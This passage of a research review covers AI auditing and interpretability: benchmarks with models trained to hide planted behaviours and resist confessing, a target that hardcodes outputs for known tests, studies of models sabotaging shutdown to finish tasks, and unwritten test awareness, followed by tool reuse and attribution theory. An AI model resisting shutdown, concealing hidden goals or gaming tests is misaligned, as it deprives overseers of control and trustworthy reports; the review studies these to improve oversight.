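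Testing tools on one target can't show which ones work well in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 targets built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one target secretly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it. For each behaviour, some targets learned from conversations that demonstrate it and others from documents that describe it. The researchers also trained every target not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

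Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the target, and the researchers added one tool at a time:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
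| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that someone else began, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs. Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points with the stricter training. No tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest targets, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training.

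The averages hide some large differences between behaviours. One of the easiest targets became sceptical when discussing specific laws on AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with two of the black-box tools. No internal tool helped with the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, but the helper model's prompts, which had the target write users' messages, exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to test.

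### Good evidence that an agent doesn't use

A tool can produce accurate clues when researchers test it alone but still not help an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model improved results largely by doing this work for the agent.

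A tool can also draw an agent away from a better method. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found a model's habit of agreeing with its users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating those faults.

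An agent may have relevant clues and still not reach the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The SAE returned entries about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for flattery.

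Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, might make better use of the same tools. The output of their internal tools also needed several rounds of filtering before it was short enough to be useful. The benchmark therefore measures a tool together with a particular agent and way of presenting the results. This is close to what an auditor needs to know, but it is a disadvantage for anyone trying to find out what an activation contains.

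### How the planting affects the result

The differences between targets suggest that the way researchers plant a behaviour partly determines which tools can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) with 61 small models (about a billion parameters each). Each model had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. The researchers planted the quirks using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

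The models still differed greatly in how easily activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens revealed their quirks. The training method that made quirks easiest to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the type of model. But quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a late stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find when a fresh model had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

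The models were far smaller than those that companies audit, so these effects may differ in size in larger models. Still, the results make it risky to rank tools using one set of planted behaviours.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users instead of planting it. Gemma-3-27B read a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and stated the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts after an agent renamed them "a" and "b" without changing what the code did. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained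 a comedy.

The researchers automated such investigations with an agent that reads 30 answers to a prompt, picks out an unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. The agent's explanation may be wrong or incomplete, so the researchers test tools only against the measured effects of the edits. These effects provide a reliable answer key even if nobody knows why the model behaved as it did.

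They then tested whether interpretability tools help predict those effects. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma, access to the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. They also found no improvement when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after an overnight attempt by another model to improve the prompts and settings.

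The tools improved some predictions, for instance by revealing that the model had memorised an association, but made others worse. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Planted behaviours are easier to find because they add something that doesn't belong. If a model is hiding the word "moon", an auditor can search the activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of Gemma's mistake was already in the prompt, and it was hard to tell which of many ordinary details was responsible. This convincingly explains why tools that succeed in auditing games can fail here.

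The test excluded steering and activation patching because anyone allowed to intervene could nearly run the experiment itself. These methods might therefore be better at finding causes. The best possible score from activations alone is unknown, but if the tools add useful information about causes, they should be able to improve on reading the conversation.

Defenders of translators often reply that the strength of these tools is suggesting hypotheses, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked this using four published NLA successes, including the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched to Russian. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In at least 6 of 10 attempts for each model and case, the first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had revealed.

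This makes the case studies less impressive as discoveries, although the comparison somewhat favors guessing, because the researchers already knew the cause when they wrote each description. An investigator would still have to find out which guess is right. NLAs can also be used to scan thousands of conversations for oddities nobody has noticed yet, which the test doesn't cover.

### Explaining an apparent refusal to shut down

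Sometimes an investigator needs no internal tool. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task, which could be a sign of a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates a similar setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini had to solve a series of maths problems, getting each one by running a command, and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that running the command again would shut the machine down before Gemini could submit its answers. Across 1,000 attempts, Gemini ran the command immediately 7% of the time. The researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including saving results or looking at a file, so the other 93% were not all sabotage.

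When the instructions mentioned that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, immediate compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining cases, Gemini's written reasoning always referred to finishing the main task or at least saving its progress. This suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. The researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than anything else, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 attempts.

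They then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer one, to try to bring out a survival drive. It still complied every time. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also stopped resisting shutdown when given the clearer instructions. Finally, the researchers restored the original instructions but requested the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

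These experiments are strong evidence that the conflict between instructions caused most of the resistance in this setup, but they don't show that clearer instructions always work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Palisade's clarified prompts were also less effective than Google DeepMind's in tests by Google DeepMind's researchers.

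A commenter under Google DeepMind's post blames the model's reasoning rather than ambiguity. The commenter's worry is that the model treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task and acts on that, and that a clear instruction overrides this reasoning in only one situation. The experiments can't rule that out. They explain why Gemini resisted here without assuming that it values survival for its own sake, but a model that resists shutdown to finish its work could still be dangerous when nobody has written the right instruction.

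### When the written reasoning leaves out the cause

Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough in the shutdown case because the reasoning mentioned the conflict, and a small change to the prompt could test whether the conflict mattered. In a third of the attempts in which Gemini didn't comply at once with the original prompt, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. There were fewer cases of non-compliance after an advance warning, but 89% of them included this suspicion.

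Investigators can't count on models to write down their suspicions that they are being tested. An auditor who searched only for written suspicions would have missed most of the signs of test awareness that NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini and Claude come from different companies and faced different tests, so the contrast between them doesn't measure how quickly written reasoning is becoming less informative.

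Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary use. When they applied their automated investigations to models that reason in writing before they answer, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from that reasoning, which sometimes misrepresented the cause. The three internal tools didn't improve predictions for these models either.

Developers can try to train models to report more fully what influenced their outputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 method that improved results by 35 percentage points on prompts where researchers had planted a hint, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. With a planted hint, the model can be trained to mention a single known cause, whereas real prompts contain many possible causes.

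Editing the prompt still works when the model's reasoning doesn't mention what influenced it, because the experiment measures what the model does. A thorough automated investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model. The results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models learned to do this about as well as Opus 4.8 did by reading the conversation. They did not seem to use any private knowledge of themselves, since a different model with the same training predicted their behaviour equally well.

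Some causes of a model's behavior can't be isolated by editing its input. For example, rewriting a test to look more realistic also changes its wording and perhaps its difficulty, so a change in behavior can't be attributed to unspoken test awareness alone. Tools that examine a model's internals are most needed for causes like this, but Karvonen and colleagues' negative result is a reason to want separate evidence before trusting the tools' results.

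## Reusing tools on a new model

Such tests evaluate a tool on particular models, and companies replace their models every few months. Someone with a new model would like to reuse the software that accesses a model's activations, as well as the probes, steering vectors and translators that took labels or computing time to make. The software mostly works on new models, but whether the trained tools do depends on how much the new model differs from the old one.

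### Hooks and the libraries built on them

Nearly all software for reading activations relies on hooks. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one part of a network, and the software calls it each time that part finishes its work. The function can copy the part's output, or it can return a different output for the rest of the network to use. Activation patching on the Dallas and Oakland prompts takes one hook of each kind:

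```
def record(output):
    saved = copy(output[last_token])    # keep this activation
    return output

def replace(output):
    output[last_token] = saved          # use it in another run
    return output

run(model, "... containing Oakland is", at layer 20: record)
run(model, "... containing Dallas is",  at layer 20: replace)
```

PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers build networks, supports hooks on any model. But developers name and arrange the parts of their models differently, so code that finds layer 20 in one model may fail on the next. TransformerLens gets around this by converting many transformers to one format. nnsight leaves the model as it is and provides a general way to read and change its activations. Captum concentrates on attribution. Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, presents a library meant to combine attribution, probing and intervention, and compares it with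 the others. Along with Interpreto and the Neuronpedia website, they cover different parts of the work:

| Tool | What it unifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Access to many transformers under one set of names | Other kinds of network, ready-made methods |
| nnsight | Reading and changing activations in any PyTorch model, locally or on a remote server | Ready-made methods |
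| Captum | More than 35 attribution methods for any PyTorch model | Changing activations |
| TDHook | More than 25 methods, including for models with several inputs and outputs | Models spread over several machines |
| Interpreto | Attribution and concept-based explanations for text models | Other kinds of data |
| Neuronpedia | Browsing SAE entries and running released NLAs on a website | Models without released tools |

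To measure performance, Poupart rebuilt the introductory examples from other libraries' documentation in TDHook and ran more than a hundred variations, changing model size, batch size and other settings. TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum at integrated gradients, an attribution method, when explaining several outputs at once. Captum computes the gradient of one output at a time, which is slower but saves memory. TransformerLens needed extra memory to convert each model, which was more of a problem with larger models, and it took up about twice as much disk space as TDHook. These differences affect how convenient a library is, but greater speed doesn't make its attributions more trustworthy.

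Model size is the main practical limit. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, more than one H100 graphics processor can hold. Saving activations adds to this. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, so keeping every layer's vector takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a transcript of 10,000 tokens. In 2025, Poupart still listed support for several processors and machines as future work. Users of nnsight can instead run experiments on models hosted by a remote service, NDIF. The service can only host models whose weights it has, so outsiders still can't attach a hook to Claude.

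### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so directions in the residual stream should keep roughly the same meanings. Activation oracles depend on this. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs only on activations from original models, so their tests on secret words and harmful advice also tested reuse. Narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces in the activations, which can make such tests too easy, so for two of the three kinds of secret, they made 90% of the fine-tuning data ordinary chat. The oracles still did at least as well as other internal methods. But the results can't show how much accuracy the oracles lost when applied to the fine-tuned models, because the original models had no secrets to find. Bersia and Gaintseva found that retraining an oracle on the fine-tuned model can make the oracle worse at finding what that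 model hides, so retraining isn't a safe alternative.

The early evidence that NLAs transfer between models was informal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of Claude but add that they "did not study this carefully". They usually start an NLA from an early snapshot of a Claude model, and it also appears to work on other versions that share the same origin. Their auditing game does not test this, because they started that NLA from the altered model itself.

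Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested reuse much more systematically. They measured how well Anthropic's released NLAs for four open models rebuilt activations from fine-tuned versions of those models, including 20 versions of each that hid a secret word. On neutral prompts, the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models explained slightly more of the variance for these secret-word versions than for the original models. On prompts about the secret, the Qwen NLA again explained more. The two Gemma NLAs explained less on average, but the drops (0.02 and 0.05) were small enough to be noise.

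The score of the NLA for Llama-3.3-70B fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and by 0.31 on prompts about the secret. It had started higher, so it still did about as well as the Qwen NLA on the original Qwen. On prompts about the secret, fine-tuning had moved Llama's activations furthest, by 0.72 times the typical spread between neutral prompts. But it had also moved Gemma-3-27B's activations by 0.52 times that spread with little loss in score, so distance is only part of the explanation.

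Heavier retraining can stop an NLA from working on a new model, even one with the same architecture and nearly the same name. Qwen2.5-Coder started from a Qwen2.5 base model, but its developers trained it on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, with a heavy emphasis on code. The NLA for the ordinary chat model could not rebuild Qwen2.5-Coder's activations to any useful degree.

An NLA can rebuild an activation well and still describe it falsely, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions were useful. They ran each altered model and its original on the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the NLA describe the difference. For most of the altered models, at least some descriptions named the secret word. Some of these successes were luck, since the NLAs often mentioned "book" whatever the secret was. Training the NLAs further on such differences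 raised the share of descriptions containing the right word from 9% to 36% on new versions of Qwen, but only from 6% to 10% on new versions of Gemma-3-12B.

They also tried versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give harmful advice. An agent that read the NLA's descriptions scored 2.67 out of 5 for identifying the problem, compared with 3.18 for one using an activation oracle and 1.80 for one that could only question the models. The best score, 3.55, came from combining Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering, none of which needs a trained translator that would have to be transferred.

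### The universality hypothesis

A model from another company was trained separately from the old one, starting from different random weights, so it will represent "Texas" with a different direction. Its activations may also have a different number of dimensions. A tool can carry over only if both models represent much the same things. According to the universality hypothesis, they do, because different networks learn similar features. In a stronger version, the features are also arranged in the same way, so if "Texas" is close to "Oklahoma" and far from "cheese" in one model, the same should be true in the other.

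*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* supports the weaker version for image models. It describes one SAE that takes activations from any of several vision models and learns to rebuild the activations of the others. The SAE's entries range from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. But this training rewards entries that work for more than one model, so the SAE would tend to find shared concepts even if most concepts were not shared.

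The stronger version is close to the platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, that models trained separately, even on different kinds of data, converge on similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this using the Jacobian lens, which provides a vector for every word a model can output. The researchers fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to another's using some of the words, then steered the second model with the rotated vectors of other words. They compared the results with steering by the second model's own vectors, by random directions, and by vectors rotated using wrongly paired words. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so it can match two sets of vectors only if they already have the same arrangement. The researchers conclude that language and vision models agree approximately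 up to a rotation.

### Mapping one activation space onto another

A more flexible map can also stretch and squash the space. To fit one, researchers run the same texts through models A and B, save the activations h_A and h_B, and choose a matrix M and a constant vector c that minimise

sum over texts of ‖h_B − (M h_A + c)‖² + λ‖M‖²

The first term is ordinary least squares. The second keeps the numbers in M small, so that a matrix with millions of entries doesn't memorise the texts. Least squares with this second term is called ridge regression.

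A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so the map's constant term c cancels out and the vector for model B is Mv. A probe w takes model A's activations as input, so researchers fit a second map, with matrix N, that converts B's activations into A's. Applying w to a converted activation gives the same result, up to a constant, as applying the probe Nᵀw directly to B's activation.

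Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A, but in the opposite order and with A's first number doubled. The activation (3, 1) in A corresponds to (1, 6) in B. The steering vector (3, −1) from the earlier example becomes (−1, 6), and the earlier probe, w = (2, −1), becomes (−1, 1). On these activations, the probe gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 in A and −1 + 6 = 5 in B. Converting the probe with the rule for steering vectors would incorrectly produce (−1, 4), which gives −1 + 24 = 23 in B.

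The first successes were mostly between models of different sizes from the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. It also moved steering vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to a 9-billion-parameter one. These vectors change the language a model replies in. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding steering vectors in a small model, where experiments take less compute, and using them in a large one. Researchers may not need to run the models to fit the map. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted it to the two models' unembedding vectors, which are weights. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters then mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter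 model.

Tools are easiest to reuse between models from the same family, because these often share training data and design choices. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used three models from different companies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps in both directions on 12,800 short Wikipedia texts, then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment between every pair of models.

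The moved probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, a moved probe with an AUC of 0.90 keeps 85% of the performance of an own probe with 0.97, because their margins over the chance level of 0.50 are 0.40 and 0.47. Steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the corresponding probe. Part of this gap comes from the AUC scale, on which probes this accurate have little room to differ. On a measure less affected by this, probes kept 65 to 79%, and they kept more than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

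Their maps also provide the strongest evidence in these experiments against shared representations. On new Wikipedia text, the maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in the receiving model's activations. On the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, they explained only 13 to 47%. The maps therefore missed most of the variance on those texts, even though a single direction for truth or sentiment still transferred. This is a serious problem for transferring a tool that answers arbitrary questions, which needs far more than one direction. It doesn't refute the universality hypothesis, because a map fitted on encyclopedia sentences might fit restaurant reviews badly even if the models shared all their features. Fitting the map on more varied text would help to distinguish a poorly fitted map from a real difference between the models.

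### One translator for several models

Developers normally have to train a new activation oracle for each new model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a translator that can read activations from other models. A small network, called an adapter, converts an activation into a series of vectors in the same format as the translator's own word vectors. These vectors go before the question, and the translator answers as if they were part of its prompt.

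The first stage of training keeps the translator's weights fixed and trains the adapter to produce vectors from which the translator can reconstruct the text given to the studied model. The second stage trains the adapter and a small set of extra weights in the translator on about 950,000 questions and answers about texts of up to 64 tokens. To use the method on another model, researchers can keep the translator with its extra weights and train only a new adapter. The word "universal" in the name refers to this shared translator, but every model, and every layer within it, still needs its own adapter.

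The researchers used Qwen3-4B as the shared translator for Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma 3 models and Yi-1.5-34B. They asked 1,500 questions about the texts the models had read, covering facts, general content and the gist. They compared the answers with reference answers using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The untrained Patchscopes scored below zero. The trained translators did much better:

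| Translator | Reading Llama-3.1-8B | Reading Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle (single model) | 0.362 | 0.234 |
| LatentQA (single model) | 0.370 | 0.327 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, built on the model it reads | 0.379 | 0.344 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, built on Qwen3-4B | 0.369 | 0.344 |
| The same, with only the adapter trained for this model | 0.346 | 0.347 |

Using another company's model as the translator for Llama lowered the score by almost nothing. Training only a new adapter lowered it slightly more for Llama and not at all for Qwen. Scores for the other models ranged from 0.354 to 0.377, and a larger translator from the Qwen family raised Llama's score to 0.388. The activation oracle's low score on Qwen came mainly from questions about facts.

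All of these translators were poor at details. Two language models graded a sample of the Universal Activation Verbalizer's answers to factual questions and rated the topic at least partly right in 64 to 70% of cases, but the details in only 24 to 30%. For one-sentence summaries, the topic was at least partly right in 8 to 16% of cases and the details in 4 to 6%. One text was about Syria withdrawing its security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the answer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. BERTScore can give such an answer a good score because it resembles the correct one.

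The test also covers only what the model had read, and the first stage of training directly teaches the adapter to preserve that text. Li and colleagues had already shown that a translator can do well on such questions by recovering the input. The results are good evidence that a translator can read another model's record of a text. Showing that it could also find a secret word or an unspoken suspicion in another company's model would require a test like those for ordinary oracles.

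A LessWrong post, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, describes an approach that needs even fewer resources. Its author used ridge regression on 1,000 sentences to fit a map from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-27B, converted 45 directions from a Qwen SAE, and used the released NLA for Gemma to describe them. The author then compared these descriptions with those from Qwen's own NLA. Descriptions of the same direction scored 0.16 higher on a standard measure of text similarity than descriptions of different directions, and 0.21 higher when the author mixed each direction with an average Gemma activation.

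Directions sometimes changed meaning between models. For example, a direction for food and recipes in Qwen became one for preparing mushrooms in Gemma. The author noticed this only because Qwen already had its own NLA and labelled SAE entries, which a new model would lack.

### What a new model costs

Simple tools are usually easier to rebuild than to transfer. Labels such as "true" or "harmful" describe the texts, so a researcher can run the same labelled texts through the new model and train a new probe in minutes. Fitting a map between the old and new models requires running many texts through both, and it produces a slightly worse probe. Steering vectors and lenses are also quick to recompute. A map is more useful when the original labels are unavailable, or when they describe the model's own behaviour and were hard to collect. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes that predict whether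 a model can answer a question correctly, a case where the labels depend on the model. The transferred probes kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance performance, even though the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer.

SAE dictionaries still need retraining for each new model, unless someone has released a set for it. Sharing a translator across models can reduce the compute needed for training. With the Universal Activation Verbalizer, one pass through the training data took 14.3 GPU-hours for a 12-billion-parameter model, compared with 33.6 when the model served as its own translator. An ordinary oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model takes only 10 GPU-hours to train. Although the recipes aren't directly comparable, this suggests that sharing a translator probably saves little compute on small models, but it could save more on large ones.

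Reuse would save the most for NLAs, which take far more computation to train, but 45 SAE directions are weak evidence that a linear map can replace that training. An auditor studying a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model can reasonably start with the existing NLA and first check how well it rebuilds the new activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used only 20 prompts per model for this check, which was enough to reveal the failure on Qwen2.5-Coder.

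## Mathematical and statistical limits on a universal method

Experiments can show that a tool fails on a new model, but they can't rule out that a better one would succeed. Several mathematical results come closer to ruling that out, each for one kind of explanation and under specific assumptions.

### Two correct explanations of one output

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of two numbers, so at the point (3, 2) it returns 3. Attribution methods divide this output between the inputs. In this example, the output is measured from a baseline where both inputs are 0.

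Gradient times input multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. Near (3, 2), the output rises with x₁ and ignores x₂, so the rates are 1 and 0 and the method credits the inputs with (3, 0). Shapley values, which come from game theory, use a different calculation. They switch the inputs from the baseline to their real values one at a time, and average each input's contribution over every possible order:

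| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ first | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

Both calculations are correct. Gradient times input describes small changes around (3, 2), where only x₁ matters. Shapley values also account for what happens when x₁ is missing and x₂ supplies an output of 2. It would be wrong to infer from the Shapley credit of 1 that raising x₂ slightly would raise the output, or from the gradient of 0 that x₂ is no use as a backup.

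Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular attribution methods, including close relatives of these two, each fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbouring inputs they use and how they measure the error. Gradient times input uses inputs scaled very slightly towards zero, while KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, switches individual features on and off. In the example, KernelSHAP's linear model gives 2 for x₁ alone and 1 for x₂ alone, although the function returns 3 and 2.

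Han and colleagues then proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the set of simple models that may serve as explanations, and define

d(f, G) = the smallest, over all g in G, of the largest error g makes on any input

If an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G). This is because, by definition, every model in G has an error of at least d(f, G) at some point, so any neighbourhood that includes that point will do. For example, the explanation "the output is x₁" is perfect wherever x₁ is larger, but at (3, 5) it gives 3 instead of 5.

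The theorem imposes no limit when d(f, G) is zero, which happens when the network is one of the permitted explanations. Any network is a perfect explanation of itself in this sense, but that doesn't help anyone understand it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a few interacting parts, so an explanation a person can follow will nearly always be simpler than a large network.

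The theorem also allows a single procedure that produces a different explanation for each neighbourhood. Han and colleagues' own framework is one example, since it identifies the best explanation for a specified neighbourhood and measure of error. And the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody will ever use.

### Attributions that are no better than guessing

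Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more damaging result about a narrower group of methods. It covers attribution methods with two properties that many people regard as marks of quality. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

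An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Shapley-value methods (SHAP) and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with a single input shows why these properties can be unhelpful. Completeness alone determines the input's credit, which must equal the model's output at the input's actual value minus its output at the baseline. Suppose model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the actual value, while model B's rises from 0 to 3 and then falls to 2, where it is still falling. The credit is 2 in both cases. Raising the input slightly would increase A's output and decrease B's, but nobody could tell from the credit which model they had.

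Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens in general. For any behaviour near the input and any credit, some model has both. It follows that any rule for guessing the behaviour from the credit must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how reliably it rules the behaviour out when it is absent. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so even a coin toss reaches this limit.

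The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough that its behavior near the input barely limits its behavior farther away, and that the baseline includes some of those distant inputs. Neural networks usually meet the first condition, while linear models don't. The theorem is about worst cases, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

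One recommended approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. To find out whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, for example, a researcher can alter the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. Agents that edited prompts to explain language models' odd behaviour worked the same way. This is about as close to a universal method as anyone has for questions about behaviour, but it needs many runs and doesn't show what happens inside the model.

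*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when two inputs carry nearly the same information. For example, a dataset may record a person's height in both centimetres and inches. One training run may produce a model that relies on the centimetres, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the inches. A faithful ranking must put a different input on top for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking can't avoid this conflict by leaving the two inputs tied.

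Anyone who explains a single finished network can give up stability. The theorem matters more to a company that retrains its model every few months, because the old ranking may be wrong for the new model even if the two models perform equally well.

### When several circuits fit

These results concern inputs and outputs. Researchers who look inside a network have much more evidence, but it still may not single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations could determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations by giving each candidate explanation e an average error:

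L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest L, apart from differences that don't matter.

The paper gives a small example where this fails. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A researcher tests whether a set of parts is the circuit responsible by setting all the other parts to 0 and checking that the output stays the same. A alone passes this test, as do B alone and the two together.

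Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. No other measure of simplicity separates them either, since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Researchers who searched toy networks exhaustively in 2025 also found many incompatible circuits and algorithms that fitted the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even after the researchers required them to be both faithful and minimal.

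Intervening on the network settles the example. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation "only B matters" wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes "only A matters" in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both parts. Adding tests like these can never enlarge the set of explanations that predict every result correctly. This is a strong argument for judging explanations by whether they predict the results of interventions.

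In the example, one can see which intervention to try, but in a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them. For instance, a researcher who found the route through Texas in the Dallas prompt might have missed the shortcut. Barez and colleagues list this problem as a basic limitation of mechanistic explanations. They also point out that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one token, while the behaviour people care about may span many tokens.

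Researchers often leave the necessary assumptions unstated. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to disclose them, examines a well-known study of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small. Treating such heads as the explanation for a behavior assumes that they account for every causal route to it, and that patching them doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. The study didn't state whether its circuit covered every route. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about SAEs, whose dictionaries can be interpretable without being unique.

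Some recent theory is more encouraging. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) includes theorems on when researchers can identify the causal graph and mechanisms of a simplified model learned from a network. These theorems help most where someone can check that a real network meets their conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is, and demonstrates it on toy and pretrained language models. That estimate might be enough for someone deciding whether to reuse an old analysis on a new model.

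### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

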